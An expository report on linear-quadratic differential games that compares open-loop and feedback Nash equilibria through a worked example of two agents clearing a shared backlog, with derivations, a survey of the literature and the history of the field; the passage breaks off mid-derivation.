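# How what agents observe of each other changes their equilibrium: open-loop and feedback play in linear-quadratic games and among AI agents

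## Games played over time and what the players can observe

A dynamic game is a mathematical model of several decision makers who repeatedly or continuously influence a shared, changing situation, each with their own costs. It is called a differential game when time is continuous and a differential equation describes how the situation changes. Such models describe rival firms that spend on advertising, an aircraft evading a missile, or tenants who heat adjoining apartments. Game theorists usually predict that the players will play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a dynamic game, that prediction depends on what the players can observe during play.

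Suppose two software agents share a backlog of support requests. No new requests arrive, and the backlog shrinks at a rate equal to the agents' combined effort. At every moment, each agent incurs a penalty equal to the square of the backlog plus the square of its own effort, so a long backlog hurts both agents, but effort hurts only the agent making it. In one version of the game, each agent sets its schedule of effort before the start and never looks at the backlog again. In the other, each agent watches the backlog and adjusts its effort to what is left.

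*Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games* (Başar and Zhu, 2011) solves a class of games that contains both versions, and its formulas give exact answers for this one. With a starting backlog of 1, the agents on schedules choose efforts that work out at 0.707 times the current backlog, and each has a total loss of 0.530. The agents who watch the backlog work at only 0.577 times its current level, and each has a total loss of 0.577, about 9 per cent more. If the two agents could commit to minimising their combined loss, each would work at 1.0 times the backlog and have a total loss of 0.500.

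In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, and whether a change would help depends on whether the other agents observe its effects and respond. Suppose one agent considers easing off for an hour. If its partner is working to a fixed schedule, the partner carries on as before, and the extra backlog remains until the agent clears it. If the partner is watching the queue, it works harder and clears some of the extra backlog, which leaves less for the agent to do later. Each agent knows the other will respond this way, so both do less than they would under fixed schedules.

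### State, action, strategy, cost

The state $x$ is the set of variables that describe the game's current situation. *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (Starr, 1969) gives the test that anyone who knows the state and all future actions can work out everything that follows. In the example, the state is a single number, the backlog. Player $i$'s action at time $t$ is $u_i(t)$, which in the example is its effort. A strategy $\gamma_i$ maps what player $i$ has observed to an action. $J_i$ is player $i$'s total cost over the whole game.

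With two players, the pair $(\gamma_1^*, \gamma_2^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$J_1(\gamma_1^*, \gamma_2^*) \le J_1(\gamma_1, \gamma_2^*) \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\gamma_1^*, \gamma_2^*) \le J_2(\gamma_1^*, \gamma_2)$$

for every strategy $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ that the players have available. "Available" is doing a lot of work there. A player who sees only the starting backlog cannot use a strategy that depends on the current one, so a change in what players observe changes the set of strategies over which these inequalities must hold. It also changes what $\gamma_2^*$ does in response when player 1 tries something else. Starr warned readers against calling a Nash solution "optimal", since all the players could almost always pay less at the same time if they could trust each other.

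A linear-quadratic (LQ) game is one in which the state changes linearly with the actions and the costs are quadratic:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + B_1u_1 + B_2u_2, \qquad J_i = \int_0^T \left(x'Q_ix + u_i'R_iu_i\right)dt.$$

Here $A$ describes how the state moves if nobody acts, $B_i$ how player $i$'s action changes the state, $Q_i$ how heavily player $i$ is penalized for each departure of the state from zero, and $R_i$ how heavily it is penalized for its own effort. The prime marks a transpose. The backlog game has $A=0$, $B_1=B_2=-1$, every $Q_i$ and $R_i$ equal to 1, and no deadline. Starr thought LQ games were probably the only non-trivial class in which one can easily work out the exact equilibrium both for players who watch the state and for players who do not, which is why the theory relies on them so heavily.

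### One player: a plan and a rule come to the same thing

With one agent removed, the remaining player faces $dx/dt = ax + bu$ and wants to minimise the integral of $qx^2 + ru^2$ over unlimited time. Doubling the starting state and every action doubles the whole path and quadruples the cost, so the lowest achievable cost from state $x$ must have the form $kx^2$, where $k$ is a number still to be found.

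At any moment the player pays $qx^2 + ru^2$, while the remaining cost $kx^2$ changes at the rate $2kx(ax+bu)$. If the player acts as well as possible, what it pays now exactly offsets the fall in what it has left to pay:

$$0 = \min_u \left[\,qx^2 + ru^2 + 2kx(ax+bu)\,\right].$$

The minimising action is $u = -(bk/r)\,x$. Substituting it and dividing by $x^2$ leaves

$$q + 2ak - \frac{b^2}{r}k^2 = 0.$$

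This is the Riccati equation for the problem, a quadratic equation whose solution gives the coefficient of the best linear rule. It has one positive root,

$$k = \frac{a + \sqrt{a^2 + qb^2/r}}{b^2/r}.$$

A lone agent facing the backlog has $k = 1$. It works at a rate equal to the backlog and pays 1 in total. With several state variables the number $k$ becomes a matrix $S$, and with a deadline $S$ varies over time according to

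$$-\frac{dS}{dt} = A'S + SA + Q - SBR^{-1}B'S,$$

which the player solves backwards from the end.

The solution $u = -(bk/r)\,x$ is a rule for choosing the control from the current state. Under this rule the state follows $x(t) = x_0e^{-ct}$ with $c = \sqrt{a^2 + qb^2/r}$, which the player can compute before the start. The player could therefore write down the plan $u(t) = -(bk/r)\,x_0e^{-ct}$ and follow it without observing the state again. Başar and Zhu give the optimum in both forms. Both produce the same path and the same cost, $kx_0^2$, because with no noise and nobody else acting, observing the state gives the player no new information.

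Starr and Ho (1968) showed in *On Some Further Properties of Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* that plans and rules can lead to different outcomes in games, unlike in problems with a single player. The difference arises only when players have different objectives. Başar and Zhu point out that if everyone minimises a single joint cost, the optimum again does not depend on who observes what.

The one-player equation is enough to show why schedules and rules lead to different efforts. Suppose the second agent uses its effort from the schedule version as a rule, working at 0.707 times whatever backlog it sees. The first agent then faces a backlog that drains by itself with $a = -0.707$, and the Riccati equation gives $k = 0.518$. The first agent cuts its effort from 0.707 to 0.518 times the backlog, which lowers its cost from 0.530 to 0.518. The partner responds to the larger backlog, and its cost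 rises to 0.612. If the partner had followed the same efforts as a fixed schedule, the cut would have raised the first agent's cost. With two players, each has its own Riccati equation containing the other's coefficient, which enters differently for schedules and for rules.

### Who observes what, and when

An information structure specifies what each player observes at each moment. Hämäläinen (1978), in *Nash and Stackelberg Solutions to General Linear-Quadratic Two Player Difference Games*, set out the three standard cases, which have since acquired these names:

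- Open-loop: player $i$ knows only the initial state $x_0$. Its strategy is a schedule, fixed at the start.
- Feedback: player $i$ knows the current state $x(t)$. Its strategy is a rule, $u_i(t) = \gamma_i(t, x(t))$.
- Closed-loop with memory: player $i$ knows the current state and every earlier one, and may respond to the whole history.

(Starr and many later papers used "closed loop" for what this report calls feedback.) In all three cases the players know the equations of the game and each other's cost functions from the outset. The cases differ only in what the players see once play begins.

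A feedback equilibrium must meet a stricter standard than the two inequalities above, because its rules must be best replies to each other from every state and date, including states that play never reaches. Başar and Zhu call this strong time consistency and compare it to subgame perfection, the requirement in ordinary game theory that threats be worth carrying out. An open-loop equilibrium need not meet this standard. If something knocked the backlog off its predicted path, the agents would keep following schedules that no longer suited it.

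When players can remember the starting backlog, a whole family of equilibria replaces a single one. On the equilibrium path, the current backlog is a known multiple of the starting one, so a player can base its effort on either, or on any blend of the two, and exert the same effort. Off the path, players using different blends respond differently, and so punish or reward deviations differently. This is called informational non-uniqueness, and Başar and Zhu exclude memory from their analysis to avoid it. Hämäläinen credits Başar with a solution for discrete-time LQ games, which is to add random disturbances to the state. The current backlog can then no longer be computed from the starting one, so the different ways of writing the strategy are no longer equivalent.

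Real groups of agents often fit none of the three. Under one-sided observation, one player observes the state or the second player, while the second player observes nothing. Under an interleaved information structure, each player observes its own subset of the others. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (Janani S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a ring in which agent 1 observes agent 2, agent 2 observes agent 3, and agent 3 observes agent 1.

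### The state, the actions, the program

"The agents can observe each other" may mean that they see the state they share, each other's actions, or the strategies behind those actions. These are easy to confuse because in the simplest games the state reveals the actions. An agent that watches the backlog continuously and knows its own effort can subtract that effort from the rate at which the backlog shrinks to find its partner's effort. With a third agent, the same subtraction gives only the other two agents' combined effort. If new requests arrive at random, it gives only an estimate.

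In other games, seeing the state is entirely separate from seeing the other players' actions. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) lists several such games. In one, an informed player sees the state and an uninformed player never does, though both see every action. In another, no player sees what the others do. Engineers who design decentralised controllers make the same distinction. *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control* (Mahajan, Martins and colleagues, 2012) treats a system whose controllers share their measurements as different from one whose controllers share their past actions.

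Neither the open-loop nor the feedback equilibrium assumes that anyone sees an agent's program or the reasoning that leads it to act. Each player infers its rival's strategy from the rival's costs, assuming that the rival is doing its best. A player who could read its rival's decision rule would also learn how the rival would respond to backlogs that never occur, which it cannot learn by watching the queue. Starr used a small example to show that a player can gain by letting a rival see its strategy. A couple must choose between a football game and a fashion show. Each prefers a different event, but both would rather go together than apart. Both joint outings are equilibria, and whoever announces a binding choice first gets their favourite. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, such disclosure never helps. Programs that read each other's code before acting can go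 beyond announcing a fixed choice, since each can make its choice depend on the other's code.

### Where the theory came from

Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation in 1948 and, according to *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, sketched the basic ideas in a paper of November 1951 called "Games of pursuit". He formally defined a differential game in *Differential Games II* (1954), and his book followed in 1965. Isaacs studied two-player zero-sum games, mostly pursuit and evasion. Starr later found that in zero-sum LQ games the open-loop and closed-loop equations reduce to the same Riccati equation, so the early theory focused on a case where the distinction between plans and rules is easy to miss.

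Starr and Ho, at Harvard, dropped the zero-sum assumption in *Nonzero-sum differential games* (1969). Their follow-up paper contains a two-stage game that may be the smallest demonstration that observation changes the equilibrium. Each player chooses between two moves at each stage. If the players commit to their moves for both stages at the start, the equilibrium costs are 3 for one player and 2 for the other. If they observe the state before choosing their second move, the equilibrium cost is 4 for each.

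The study of information structures developed separately, in work on teams, whose members share a single cost but know different things. Many people supposed that linear rules were always best for a linear system with a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, observed that the proof covered only a single controller with perfect memory, and produced a case outside those limits where a nonlinear rule does better than any linear one. He later proposed a general description, which Mahajan and colleagues still use, that treats each controller at each moment as a separate decision maker and lists what each one knows. Ho and Chu, in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, ordered decision makers by who acts before whom. They found that linear rules are again optimal if anyone whose action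 can affect a colleague also passes on everything they knew when they acted. Extra information can never raise a team's cost, but Başar and Zhu stress that it can raise costs in games between players with different costs, as it does in the backlog example.

Starr's 1969 report also lists cases it does not address, in which measurements of the state are noisy, some players observe the state while others do not, players see only part of the state, or players are unsure of their rivals' cost functions. He considered it hopeless to attempt any of these before the two pure cases were better understood. In 2026, Janani S K and colleagues gave a general procedure for LQ games in which each player observes only some of the others.

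## Deriving the open-loop and feedback equilibria

To find its best reply in a dynamic game, a player solves a one-player control problem, taking the other player's strategy as given. If the other player follows a fixed schedule, its actions are a known function of time, $u_2(t)$, which the first player cannot change. If the other player observes the state, its actions follow a rule, $u_2 = \gamma_2(t,x)$, so the first player can influence them by changing the state. Each case has its own standard solution method.

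Both derivations use the abbreviation $S_i = B_iR_i^{-1}B_i'$, which is large when player $i$'s control has a large effect on the state relative to the penalty for using it. In the backlog game, $S_1 = S_2 = 1$.

### Best replies to a schedule

Pontryagin's principle, which Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues in Moscow worked out in the 1950s, gives conditions that an optimal schedule must satisfy. It attaches to every moment a costate $\lambda_i(t)$, the marginal cost to player $i$ of a slightly higher state at that moment, counting everything the player will pay from then on. The player chooses its action at each moment to minimise

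$$H_i = x'Q_ix + u_i'R_iu_i + \lambda_i'(Ax + B_1u_1 + B_2u_2).$$

The first two terms are what the player pays now. The last is the rate at which the state is changing, priced at the costate. Setting the derivative with respect to $u_i$ to zero gives $u_i = -\tfrac12R_i^{-1}B_i'\lambda_i$. The costate follows its own equation, which runs backwards from the end of the game:

$$-\frac{d\lambda_i}{dt} = 2Q_ix + A'\lambda_i, \qquad \lambda_i(T) = 0.$$

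A small increase in the state raises the player's immediate cost by $2Q_ix$ per unit. It also affects later costs through the part that persists, which depends on $A$. The other player's behaviour does not appear in this equation because the other player will carry out the same schedule with or without the increase.

Substituting both players' actions into the state equation gives $dx/dt = Ax - \tfrac12S_1\lambda_1 - \tfrac12S_2\lambda_2$. The state and the two costates form one linear system, with the state known at the start and the costates at the end. Engwerda and Weeren (1995), in *The open-loop Nash equilibrium in LQ-games revisited*, work directly from this system. Each player's cost is strictly convex in its own actions, so any schedules that satisfy the system are an equilibrium.

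To get from the system to a Riccati equation, suppose that each costate is a linear function of the state, $\lambda_i = 2P_i(t)x(t)$. Differentiating this and substituting the two equations above leaves

$$-\frac{dP_1}{dt} = A'P_1 + P_1A + Q_1 - P_1S_1P_1 - P_1S_2P_2, \qquad P_1(T) = 0,$$

and the same equation with 1 and 2 exchanged. The equilibrium actions are $u_i(t) = -R_i^{-1}B_i'P_i(t)x^*(t)$, where $x^*(t)$ is the path that the players computed before the start.

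The same steps work in discrete time and with limits on the players' choices. *Generalized open-loop Nash equilibria in linear-quadratic difference games* (Mohapatra and Reddy, 2023) adds capacity limits that link the players' choices at every stage, as when several users send traffic over one network. Each limit adds a multiplier to the costate equation, and the multiplier is zero when the limit does not bind.

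### Best replies to a rule

Dynamic programming, the method behind the one-player equation of the previous section, suits the feedback case because it finds the best action from every state and not only along one path. Let $x'K_1(t)x$ be the least that player 1 can pay from state $x$ at time $t$, given that player 2 uses the linear rule $u_2 = -R_2^{-1}B_2'K_2x$. What player 1 pays at each moment must again offset the fall in what it has left to pay:

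$$-x'\frac{dK_1}{dt}x = \min_{u_1}\left[x'Q_1x + u_1'R_1u_1 + 2x'K_1(Ax + B_1u_1 - S_2K_2x)\right].$$

The minimising action is $u_1 = -R_1^{-1}B_1'K_1x$. From player 1's side, player 2's rule has simply changed the way the state moves by itself, from $A$ to $A - S_2K_2$. Substituting the action gives

$$-\frac{dK_1}{dt} = A'K_1 + K_1A + Q_1 - K_1S_1K_1 - K_1S_2K_2 - K_2S_2K_1, \qquad K_1(T) = 0,$$

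with a matching equation for player 2.

### The term that differs

The two equations are the same except for the last term of the second, $-K_2S_2K_1$. To see where it comes from, go back to the costate. When player 2 uses a rule, a slightly higher state changes player 2's action by $\partial\gamma_2/\partial x$, and player 1 has to allow for that:

$$-\frac{d\lambda_1}{dt} = 2Q_1x + A'\lambda_1 + \left(\frac{\partial\gamma_2}{\partial x}\right)'B_2'\lambda_1.$$

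With the linear rule and $\lambda_1 = 2K_1x$, the new term is $-2K_2S_2K_1x$, which accounts for how player 2 will react to the state that player 1's actions produce. The term $-K_1S_2K_2$, which appears in both equations, accounts only for the effect of player 2's actions on the state.

The extra term is the transpose of the one before it, so their sum is symmetric. The open-loop equations lack this term, so in general neither they nor their solutions are symmetric. Sun and Yong (2018), in *Linear–quadratic stochastic two-person nonzero-sum differential games*, identify this difference in symmetry as the main reason the two equilibria differ and show that it persists when noise disturbs the state.

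The solutions also have different meanings. In the feedback equilibrium, $x_0'K_1(0)x_0$ is player 1's cost. $P_1$ does not give the corresponding cost in the open-loop equilibrium, because it measures the cost of extra state to player 1 with player 2's schedule held fixed, whereas a different starting state would change both players' schedules. *Algorithms for computing Nash equilibria in deterministic LQ games* (Engwerda, 2006) therefore uses a further linear equation to find the open-loop equilibrium costs.

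The open-loop equilibrium is still easier to compute. Its Riccati equations, unlike the feedback ones, come from a linear system, so the eigenvectors of a single matrix give their solutions. When Engwerda reviewed the methods for computing feedback equilibria, none could find every equilibrium of a game with several state variables, and the iterative schemes in use found only one, if they converged.

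### The backlog game worked through

In the backlog game every coefficient is 1 or 0, the game has no deadline, and the two agents are identical. The open-loop equation becomes $0 = 1 - p^2 - p^2$, so $2p^2 = 1$ and each agent works at $p = 0.707$ times the backlog on the planned path. The feedback equation has an extra $k^2$ term, so it becomes $3k^2 = 1$ and each agent works at $k = 0.577$ times whatever backlog it sees. Many papers write this game as $dx/dt = u_1 + u_2$, which makes these efforts negative.

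We can get the same numbers without a Riccati equation by working out how much an agent loses by leaving one more small unit of backlog. Leaving it saves the agent $2u$ in effort, and in equilibrium that saving must equal the loss. We can ignore changes to the agent's own later effort, because that effort is already optimal and small changes to it have no first-order effect.

If the partner is on a schedule, the extra unit stays in the queue. The rest of the backlog shrinks at rate $2p$, and because the penalty is quadratic, the extra unit costs twice the backlog at each later moment. In total that is

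$$\int_0^\infty 2x\,e^{-2ps}\,ds = \frac{x}{p} = 1.414\,x.$$

If the partner watches the queue, it clears the extra unit at rate $k$, so the cost shrinks faster:

$$\int_0^\infty 2x\,e^{-2ks}e^{-ks}\,ds = \frac{2x}{3k} = 1.155\,x.$$

Each agent's effort is half the harm it counts from an extra unit of backlog, which is 0.707 times the backlog in the open-loop equilibrium and 0.577 times in the feedback equilibrium. In the joint optimum, the extra unit also stays in the queue until an agent plans to clear it, but the agents count the harm to both of them. That harm is $2.0\,x$, so each works at 1.0 times the backlog.

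If both agents work at $g$ times the backlog, each agent's total loss is $(1+g^2)/(4g)$. This falls as $g$ rises towards 1, so the agents work too little in both equilibria, and less in the feedback equilibrium than in the open-loop one. The totals divide as follows.

| | Effort per unit of backlog | Penalty for backlog | Penalty for effort | Total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both watch the backlog | 0.577 | 0.433 | 0.144 | 0.577 |
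| Both on schedules | 0.707 | 0.354 | 0.177 | 0.530 |
| Joint optimum | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Agents who watch the backlog each lose 0.032 less to effort than agents on schedules, but 0.079 more to the larger backlog. Each correctly expects the other to clear part of what it leaves, and would do worse by working harder alone. But because both leave more work, the help each expects doesn't make up for the work the other has left.

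The gap depends on there being time for the partner to react. With a deadline at $T$ and no penalty afterwards, the two equations have the solutions

$$p(t) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\tanh\!\left(\sqrt2\,(T-t)\right), \qquad k(t) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\tanh\!\left(\sqrt3\,(T-t)\right).$$

With two units of time left, both coefficients are within 1 per cent of their no-deadline values. With half a unit left, they are 0.431 and 0.404. As the deadline approaches, both shrink towards zero and become approximately equal to the time remaining. Right before the deadline, an agent gains almost nothing from its partner's reaction because the partner has almost no time to clear anything.

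### Surprises and commitments

Suppose half a unit of new requests arrives without warning. Agents on fixed schedules don't observe the change, and their planned efforts add up to exactly one unit of work, which is only enough for the original backlog. The extra half-unit therefore stays in the queue, and each agent keeps incurring a loss of 0.25 per unit of time forever. Agents who watch the backlog apply the same coefficient of 0.577 to the larger backlog, which is still each agent's best reply to the other.

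Open-loop schedules are time-consistent, meaning they stay optimal along their own path. If nothing unexpected happens, and someone stops the agents halfway, tells them the current backlog and asks for new schedules, they will write out the remainder of the old ones. The feedback equilibrium is also subgame perfect, a stricter property that requires the strategies to remain an equilibrium even after an unexpected change in the backlog.

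The two schedules are still a Nash equilibrium when both agents can see the queue. If its partner will carry out a fixed schedule whatever happens, an agent can already calculate the whole path, so seeing the queue gives it no advantage. Its own schedule therefore remains a best reply, even though it could use a rule instead. But this equilibrium isn't believable, because after a surprise neither agent would want to continue with its schedule, and each knows this about the other. Subgame perfection eliminates the schedules and leaves the pair of 0.577 rules.

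The open-loop equilibrium is therefore a sensible prediction only if something holds the players to their plans. Engwerda describes players who submit their actions for the whole game to an authority that enforces them as binding commitments. A promise to make new schedules whenever the backlog departs from the plan can't replace this enforcement, because an agent that knows its partner will re-plan knows that its partner's effort depends on the backlog. It then has the same reason to leave work behind as an agent whose partner follows a rule.

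Commitment lowers both agents' costs here, but it also prevents them from responding to the half-unit of new requests. Which effect matters more depends on how noisy the game is, and the deterministic equations leave out noise.

### The same actions written two ways

An open-loop equilibrium can be written in the same form as a feedback equilibrium. On the planned path, each agent's effort is 0.707 times the current backlog, so we can write its schedule as the rule $u = 0.707x$. Sun and Yong call this the closed-loop representation of an open-loop equilibrium. They prove that in general it differs from the closed-loop equilibrium, which is their term for what this report calls the feedback equilibrium.

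The two equilibria differ in what each player holds fixed when it considers a deviation. In an open-loop equilibrium, it holds the other player's actions fixed, while in a feedback equilibrium it holds the other player's rule fixed, so the other player's actions change with the state. As the previous section showed, an agent that treats $u = 0.707x$ as its partner's rule will cut its own effort, so two agents with this rule are not in a feedback equilibrium.

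The path of the feedback equilibrium is not an open-loop equilibrium either. If one agent's efforts under the 0.577 rules are fixed as a schedule, the second agent can work harder without losing any of the first agent's help. The second agent's best reply is then to start at 0.732 instead of 0.577, which lowers its cost from 0.577 to 0.567.

Sun and Yong work out a case with noise. Two players push on a single state, random shocks hit the state in proportion to its size, and each player tries to minimize the sum of its own squared effort and the squared final state. Their "open-loop" players know more than those in the backlog game, since their actions may depend on the shocks as they occur, but they still do not respond to each other's deviations. With time $\tau$ remaining, each player pushes back at $e^\tau/(2e^\tau-1)$ times the state in the open-loop equilibrium and $e^\tau/(3e^\tau-2)$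 times the state in the closed-loop equilibrium. Both multipliers equal 1 at the deadline. One unit of time earlier they are 0.613 and 0.442, and far from the deadline they approach one half and one third. Effort is lower in the closed-loop equilibrium because each player's deviation changes what the other does, so a player can respond to all the randomness in a game and still have open-loop incentives.

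Papers often call the rewritten version a "feedback" solution, which is confusing. Astolfi and Sassano, in *Constructive design of open-loop Nash equilibrium strategies that admit a feedback synthesis*, study open-loop equilibria in this form. They find that when the players move the state through independent channels, a single Riccati equation can replace the usual one per player, for any number of players. Sassano, Mylvaganam and Astolfi (2022), in *On the analysis of open-loop Nash equilibria admitting a feedback synthesis*, study such equilibria in nonlinear games, where partial differential equations replace the asymmetric Riccati equations. In both papers, "feedback" describes how the players carry out the strategy, and the equilibrium is still the open-loop one.

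### When the open-loop equations fail

Engwerda and Weeren showed that a solution to the open-loop Riccati equations guarantees an open-loop equilibrium in an LQ game, but that an equilibrium can exist even when the equations have no solution. Papers on LQ games often stated that a solution was necessary as well as sufficient.

Their counterexample has two state variables and specially chosen penalties on the final state. They reduce the existence question to whether a matrix that depends on the length of the game is invertible. For a game of length 0.1 it is not, so a unique equilibrium does not exist for every starting state. For a game of length 0.11 the matrix is invertible, so the equilibrium exists. But the Riccati equations are solved backwards from the end of the game, and their solution breaks down when 0.1 remains, before it reaches the start of the longer game.

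The equilibrium still exists and the players' schedules are well defined when 0.1 remains, but the assumption $\lambda_i = 2P_ix$ is false at that moment. By then the schedules have brought the state onto the same line from every possible starting state, so two games that began from different states can be at the same point with different plans still to carry out. No function of the current state can produce both plans, so this open-loop equilibrium has no closed-loop representation.

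Such cases need at least two state variables. Engwerda and Weeren prove that with one state variable, one action per player and nonnegative weights, the Riccati equations always have a solution and the open-loop equilibrium is unique on a finite horizon. For games with more variables, Engwerda shows a corrected version of the old statement. If each player's own control problem has a solution, the Riccati equations are solvable exactly when the game has an open-loop equilibrium for its full length and for every shorter length.

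One kind of equilibrium can also exist without the other. Sun and Yong give an example in each direction, and in both, the players' own actions create the noise.

In the first game, both players want the final state to be close to zero, and neither is penalized for effort. The state moves with the sum of their actions, and the size of the random shocks depends on the difference between them. If both players follow schedules that push equally hard, the shocks vanish and the state can reach zero before the deadline. Any sufficiently quick schedule works, so the game has infinitely many open-loop equilibria. It has no closed-loop equilibrium, because each player's best response to the other's rule is to push harder than the other by exactly the current value of the state, and they cannot both do that.

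In the second example, player 1 wants the state near zero, while player 2 gains from a large state and controls only the size of the shocks. If player 1 watches the state and pulls it back toward zero, the penalty player 2 bears for large shocks exceeds what it gains from them, and in equilibrium player 2 does nothing. If player 1's actions do not respond to what player 2 does, player 2 can always gain by making the shocks larger, so no open-loop equilibrium exists.

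One example depends on free effort and the other on a player who wants a large state, and the backlog game has neither feature. Still, the examples show that, in general, neither equilibrium approximates the other.

### Games without a deadline

On an infinite horizon, Engwerda (2005), in *Uniqueness Conditions for the Infinite-Planning Horizon Open-Loop Linear Quadratic Differential Game*, gives exact conditions for a unique open-loop equilibrium from every starting state. There are two:

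1. Each player's own control problem has a solution that brings the state to zero, taking the other player's actions as known.
2. The coupled open-loop Riccati equations, with the time derivatives set to zero, have a "strongly stabilizing" solution.

A solution is stabilizing if the state converges to zero when the players use it. It is strongly stabilizing if, in addition, any costates other than the ones it prescribes fail to converge to zero. The state and costates form a linear system, and all of them must converge to zero in equilibrium. If only one choice of initial costates achieves this, as the second requirement ensures, the game has one equilibrium. If more than one does, Engwerda shows that the game has infinitely many. An open-loop game that has an equilibrium from every starting state therefore has either one or infinitely many.

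The backlog game is a good place to see this. Let the backlog grow by itself at a rate of $a$ times its size, perhaps because unanswered customers write again:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax - u_1 - u_2.$$

The system of one state and two costates has three modes, with growth rates $-a$, $\sqrt{a^2+2}$ and $-\sqrt{a^2+2}$. If $a$ is zero or negative, only the third mode decays, and the open-loop equilibrium is unique. If $a$ is positive, the first mode also decays, and there are infinitely many equilibria. When $a = 1$, all of them have the same backlog path, and the agents' combined effort is always 2.73 times the backlog. The equilibria differ only in how the agents split that effort, since one agent can take over $d\,e^{-t}$ of the other's work for any constant $d$.

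There are many open-loop equilibria because the backlog grows by itself. If the total work falls even slightly short, the backlog and each agent's cost eventually grow without bound. Each agent must therefore supply exactly the work that the other's schedule leaves undone, and many ways of dividing the work satisfy this condition for both agents. In every equilibrium except the equal split, one agent ends up with negative effort, which is possible in the model but not in a support queue, so some of this multiplicity is an artefact of the model. Enough discounting also removes the multiplicity. A player who discounts the future at rate $r$ behaves as if the growth rate $a$ were smaller by $r/2$, so the open-loop equilibrium is unique again once $r$ is at least $2a$.

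### Several feedback equilibria

In a game with a fixed end time, the linear feedback equilibrium is unique if it exists, because the players solve their equations backwards from a known end point. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (2025) makes this argument for discrete time.

That paper explains that the players' coefficients at each stage solve a system of linear equations whose inputs come from the next stage. If those equations have exactly one solution at every stage, the resulting rules are the only feedback equilibrium.

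Without a deadline there is no end point to start from, and several pairs of rules may sustain themselves. Engwerda works through a game with one state variable that grows at 3 times its own size, where each player's action has a strength of 2 and the state penalty has a weight of 2. It has three linear feedback equilibria:

| | Player 1's rule | Player 2's rule | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
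|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $-1.457x$ | $-1.457x$ | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Player 1 does more | $-2x$ | $-x$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Player 2 does more | $-x$ | $-2x$ | 0.5 | 1 |

If player 2 responds only weakly to the state, player 1 must respond strongly to keep the state from growing. Player 2's best response is then to respond weakly. Each player would prefer to be the one who responds weakly, and the game does not determine which player that will be.

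The same thing happens in the backlog game if the backlog grows fast enough. Subtracting one agent's equation from the other's leaves $(k_1 - k_2)(k_1 + k_2 - 2a) = 0$, so the agents either use the same coefficient or use coefficients that add up to $2a$. In the second case the coefficients are $a \pm \sqrt{a^2-1}$, and this unequal pair exists only when $a$ is greater than 1. The original game, with $a = 0$, has a single linear feedback equilibrium, so the comparison of 0.577 with 0.707 does not depend on a choice among equilibria. For growth rates between 0 and 1, the open-loop game has infinitely many equilibria, while the feedback game has only one that is linear.

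*The Solution Set of the n-Player Scalar Feedback Nash Algebraic Riccati Equations* gives the maximum number of feedback equilibria for $N$ players and one state variable as $2^N - 1$, which is 3 for two players and 31 for five. *Properties of feedback Nash equilibria in scalar LQ differential games* characterises when such a game has no equilibrium, one or several, and how this changes as new players enter. *Feedback Nash equilibria for scalar N-player linear quadratic dynamic games* (Nortmann, Sassano and Mylvaganam, 2024) uses a graphical representation of the solutions to derive conditions for the number of equilibria in discrete time.

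A game with several state variables can have infinitely many equilibria, even among linear rules. *On finite-horizon approximation of an infinite-horizon feedback Nash equilibrium* (2025) constructs an example from a one-variable game with two solutions. It applies one solution along one direction of a two-dimensional state and the other along the perpendicular direction, then rotates the pair of directions. Every angle of rotation gives another equilibrium. Bressan and Nguyen (2016), in *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games*, consider feedback equilibria that need not be linear. They find that a game with one state variable and discounted costs typically has either one such equilibrium or infinitely many.

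### What a long deadline selects

A natural way to choose among these equilibria is to give the game a deadline, which makes the feedback equilibrium unique, and then move the deadline further away. This works well for open-loop play. Engwerda and Weeren prove that with one state variable the finite-horizon equilibrium always converges to the same stationary one, whatever the penalty on the final state. In the backlog game, this is the 0.707 solution. With more state variables, their proof needs a condition on how the modes of the system separate. Sun, Wu and Yuan (2026), in *Turnpike Property of Nonzero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, add that under similar conditions a long open-loop equilibrium spends most of its time exponentially close to the solution of a two-objective optimisation problem. Economists call this a turnpike property because drivers spend most of a long trip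 on the fast road.

By contrast, *Asymptotic analysis of linear feedback Nash equilibria in nonzero-sum linear–quadratic differential games* (1999) found that under feedback play the limit depends strongly on the penalties that the players attach to the final state. In Engwerda's game with three equilibria, the limit is the equal equilibrium only if the two players have identical final penalties, which keep their equations identical all the way back. If player 1's final penalty is even slightly larger, the difference between their coefficients grows as one works backwards. With a distant enough deadline, the early part of the game then approaches the equilibrium in which player 1 does more and incurs twice the loss of player 2.

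## When only some players observe the others

Each agent's total loss is 0.530 when both work through the backlog on fixed schedules and 0.577 when both watch the backlog. In a third case, agent 1 watches the backlog, agent 2 sets a schedule before the start, and both know which of them is watching.

### One agent watches and the other does not

Agent 2's effort is a known function of time, so agent 1 faces a one-player problem with some help on the way. The least it can pay from backlog $x$ at time $t$ has the form $x^2 + 2h(t)x + g(t)$. The coefficient of $x^2$ is 1, as it is for a lone agent, because nobody else will respond to backlog that the plan did not foresee. Agent 1's best effort is half the derivative of this cost:

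$$u_1 = x + h(t).$$

The function $h(t)$ is negative and measures how much agent 1 can ease off because of the work agent 2 has scheduled.

Agent 2 can work out this rule in advance. If it leaves an extra unit of backlog, agent 1 will clear the unit at rate 1, which is faster than the rate of 0.577 when both agents watch. To find the efforts, suppose the backlog shrinks at rate $m$ and compare the harm that each agent counts from an extra unit, as in the previous section:

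$$\text{agent 1: } \int_0^\infty 2x\,e^{-ms}\,ds = \frac{2x}{m}, \qquad \text{agent 2: } \int_0^\infty 2x\,e^{-ms}e^{-s}\,ds = \frac{2x}{m+1}.$$

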